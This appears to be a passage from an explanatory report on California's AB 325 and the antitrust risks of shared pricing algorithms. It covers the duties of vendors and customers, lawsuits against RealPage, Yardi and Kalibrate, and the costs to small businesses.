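Suppose two hospitals each employ 250 nurses at $60 an hour, and both subscribe to a program that collects hospitals' planned pay rises. Each would have offered 4%, but the program recommends 2% and both accept. A nurse who works 1,800 hours a year earns $2,160 less than she would have with the 4% rise, and the 500 nurses together earn $1.08 million less.

This is the pooled design with employers in place of landlords, and it carries the same high risk. A program that used only a hospital's own vacancies and resignations would be low-risk, and one that also read public job advertisements would fall between the two. Ordinary salary surveys may also pose a risk for employers, because the definition covers a methodology that merely influences pay.

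The definition is less clear when employers compete for workers but not customers. A warehouse and a supermarket may hire the same people, but AB 325 doesn't specify whether "competitor data" includes data from a firm that competes only for labour. It probably does, since the law expressly treats pay as a price and the clause would otherwise exclude much of the competition for workers.

Clause (b) may be hard to apply to platforms that set prices for independent contractors. In *Gill v. Uber and Lyft*, drivers are suing in a California state court under antitrust and unfair competition law. According to Towards Justice's summary, they argue that the companies call them independent contractors but deny them control over prices. A driver suing a similar platform under clause (b) would have to show that drivers, and not only the company, use its algorithm, and that the algorithm uses competitor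 data. The platform could also argue that it sets the fare itself, so there is no recommendation for the driver to adopt.

### What a vendor is responsible for

A vendor knows things its customers may not, including who else uses the tool and whose records affect a recommendation. It will therefore find it harder to claim that it didn't know. It can also reduce the risk for all its customers at once by changing the product.

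User meetings are one of the easiest risks to control. According to the Justice Department, RealPage's federal settlement bars it from discussing pricing strategies, or market trends based on nonpublic data, at meetings about its rent-setting software. Other vendors could sensibly adopt the same rule. A trainer can show landlords how to limit price changes without asking what they plan to charge for renewals.

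Ryan and his co-authors expect vendors and customers to argue over contractual indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses, and over guarantees about where data comes from. An indemnity from a small vendor may be worth little if the damages exceed what the vendor can pay. A customer would gain more from terms that let it reject any recommendation, bar the vendor from using the customer's private data for anyone else, and require notice before the data sources change.

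Some vendors have "give-to-get" terms, like those the renters alleged in *Mach v. Yardi*. Paul, Weiss suggests that these terms could count as coercion, but that seems doubtful because requiring a landlord's data does not force the landlord to charge any particular rent. The terms pose a greater risk under clause (a), because they are evidence that customers exchanged private information.

Being based outside California does not exempt a vendor from AB 325, because clause (b) refers to products or services in California, not to where the vendor is located. This applies to vendors such as Kalibrate, which has its headquarters in Manchester, England.

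In some Californian cities, a landlord that complies with AB 325 can still violate a local ordinance. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) describes a wave of suits filed in July and August 2026, including one against Greystar under San Francisco's ordinance and one against the landlord UDR under San Diego's. In San Francisco, each month of use in each flat may be a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1,000. A landlord that used a banned program for 100 flats for a year could owe up to $1.2 million in penalties, in addition to damages. The firm warns landlords not to rely on a vendor's "antitrust compliant" label, because a product can satisfy a federal settlement and still fall under a city's ban.

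### Why sales language matters as evidence

Plaintiffs rarely find a document in which competitors agree to keep prices up, but they may find a vendor's brochure that every competitor received before signing. If the vendor promised in it that customers would stop undercutting one another, a court can treat the brochure as an invitation to collude and the signed licence as an acceptance. The judge in *Duffy v. Yardi* did so when he let that case proceed.

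Promises of higher profits are much less harmful to a vendor in court. California Insider's *California Residents Sue Gas Stations Alleging AI Price Fixing* reports Kalibrate's claim that its AI raises a station's profit by an average of $331 a week, which would be about 1.3 cents a gallon for a station that sells 25,000 gallons a week. Software could achieve this just by forecasting demand better. Kalibrate's alleged warning about a "downward spiral" is more useful to the drivers who are suing, because one station can't prevent a price war if its rivals keep cutting prices.

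The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted an even more damaging statement, one that a jury could understand without an economist's help. The government alleges that a RealPage vice president spoke of a "greater good in everybody succeeding", as opposed to landlords competing in a way that "keeps the entire industry down".

Rico (2026), in *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*, quotes the drivers' allegation that Kalibrate promises stations they can avoid competing if they "surrender their pricing decisions" to its software. This is the drivers' account of the promise, and a court would want to see what Kalibrate told its customers.

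Exaggerated sales language can also hurt a vendor. If a brochure claims insight into every competitor but the program uses only public prices, the vendor will have to tell a judge that its own advertising was misleading. *Mach v. Yardi* shows that a vendor can win despite aggressive marketing if its source code contradicts the allegations, but it is better off not needing that defence. Rewriting the brochure now would not remove the old one from evidence.

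### What a customer can do

Cary and colleagues suggest that a company ask what competitor data a tool uses and how, whether competitors use the same tool, whether anyone at the company has discussed the tool with competitors, and how it is described in the company's emails and the vendor's marketing.

If a customer learns which competitors use the tool, plaintiffs can use that knowledge as evidence of a conspiracy. But a customer that never asks can't tell whether AB 325 applies. It can avoid most of this problem by asking the vendor whether the tool has other users, without asking for their names, and it should not ask its rivals.

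A company's most useful record may be the one it makes before buying pricing software. If a landlord writes down that the program will save its manager ten hours a week and forecast vacancies better, the note shows that the landlord had a reason to buy it even if no rival used it. A note that "everyone else is on it, so rents should hold" would instead help tenants suing the landlord.

Ryan and his co-authors also advise keeping records of rejected recommendations. Suppose the program recommends $2,200 and A's manager charges $2,050 because nine flats are empty. A dated note recording that reason is good evidence of independent judgement. Changing the rent to $2,195 once a month just to create a record would be nearly worthless, because the tenants' expert could see how closely A's rents followed the program's recommendations. A landlord with a high acceptance rate should be able to explain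 why the recommendations suited its own building.

The same lawyers suggest that vendors consider monitoring how often customers accept recommended prices. The vendor's lawyers might find in an annual check that customers no longer think about their prices. But if sales staff also get the figures and phone customers who reject too many recommendations, the monitoring starts to look like pressure to accept them.

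Morgan Lewis advises landlords to record, for each property, which product they used, which data it relied on and when they turned features on or off. A landlord that stopped using rivals' private data in March may owe penalties only for the months before that, but it needs a way to prove the date.

### How companies have responded

The best-documented product changes began before AB 325 existed. After San Francisco passed its ban in 2024, RealPage announced that it would stop using nonpublic competitor data to calculate rents there, and that customers elsewhere could choose the same setting. It later removed other landlords' private data from recommendations for all customers. When it settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, RealPage said the agreement mostly committed it to changes it had been making for more than a year. According to a fact sheet quoted in Bisnow's *RealPage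 Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*, clients could expect "limited product adjustments".

AB 325 therefore had little to do with those changes. Lawsuits and local bans came first, and AB 325 doesn't prohibit the use of private data. The law may give RealPage a reason to keep the changes in California when the federal judgment ends.

Vendors publicly emphasise that customers are free to choose their own prices. Yardi (2023) said that its program does not "mandate" rents and moves them both up and down. RealPage (2024) said that customers have complete discretion and "are never punished for declining recommendations". RealPage allegedly demanded written reasons for each rejection, which may not be punishment but would have made declining harder. Since AB 325 passed, Yardi has repeated that it relies on public data and each customer's own data, and it has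 not announced a change to the product.

RealPage's chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, said in Real Estate News' *How RealPage is turning the page after DOJ settlement* (2026) that lawyers had advised some of the company's best customers to stay away from its product show in case meeting one another there led to accusations of collusion. The California Apartment Association, a landlords' trade group, has tried to reassure its members, telling them that claims of a ban on pricing algorithms, or on any tool that uses comparable market data, "are not accurate".

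Law firms recommend new contract terms, but software licences are usually confidential, so it is hard to tell how many vendors have adopted them.

### Whether small firms lose useful tools

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that pricing algorithms save businesses money by replacing manual work, and that vague rules would deter firms, especially small ones, from using them. Most of the designs in the table remain available, however. Sheppard Mullin doubts that the law prohibits anything in practice that wasn't already illegal. If that is right, businesses would have little reason to give up a legal tool.

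RealPage's experience partly supports that reply. Wakeham said no customers had left because of the federal lawsuit, although by then RealPage had removed rivals' private data from its recommendations. But he has an obvious interest in saying so, and many customers may stay for RealPage's other products, since the software in the lawsuit brought in only 7% of the company's revenue.

Small firms' use of such tools seems to vary by industry. The California Apartment Association (2025), writing about San Diego's ordinance, said that "mom and pop" landlords do not commonly use the kind of software it targets. For holiday lets, by contrast, the trade blog Rental Scale-Up describes Beyond Pricing, PriceLabs and Wheelhouse as the most popular pricing tools for hosts, and explains that such tools can lower a host's rates when similar properties lower theirs. Such a tool would probably be a common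 pricing algorithm, but a host does not break the law simply by subscribing to one.

Small Business Majority, an advocacy group, supported the bill, so small businesses did not all side with the Chamber. But positions taken in 2025 don't show what happened after January 2026, and there seems to be no published count of firms that have dropped a tool because of AB 325.

Losing private data could also make the remaining tools less accurate. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, argues that private rents are typically lower than advertised ones, so including them led to lower rents. If landlord B advertises $2,200 but its tenants pay $2,050 after discounts, a program using only the advertised rent might recommend too high a rent to landlord A. This is possible, but Weissman gave no figures, and Calder-Wang and Kim's study suggests that the shared software raised rents on average.

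Legal costs may matter more to a small firm than the quality of the data. Suppose a host pays $60 a month for a pricing tool that brings in an extra $150, a net gain of $90. A single $2,000 legal review would cost more than the host gains in 22 months. The vendor could spread that cost across its customers by paying for one review and telling them all, in plain language, what data the tool uses and that they may ignore its recommendations.
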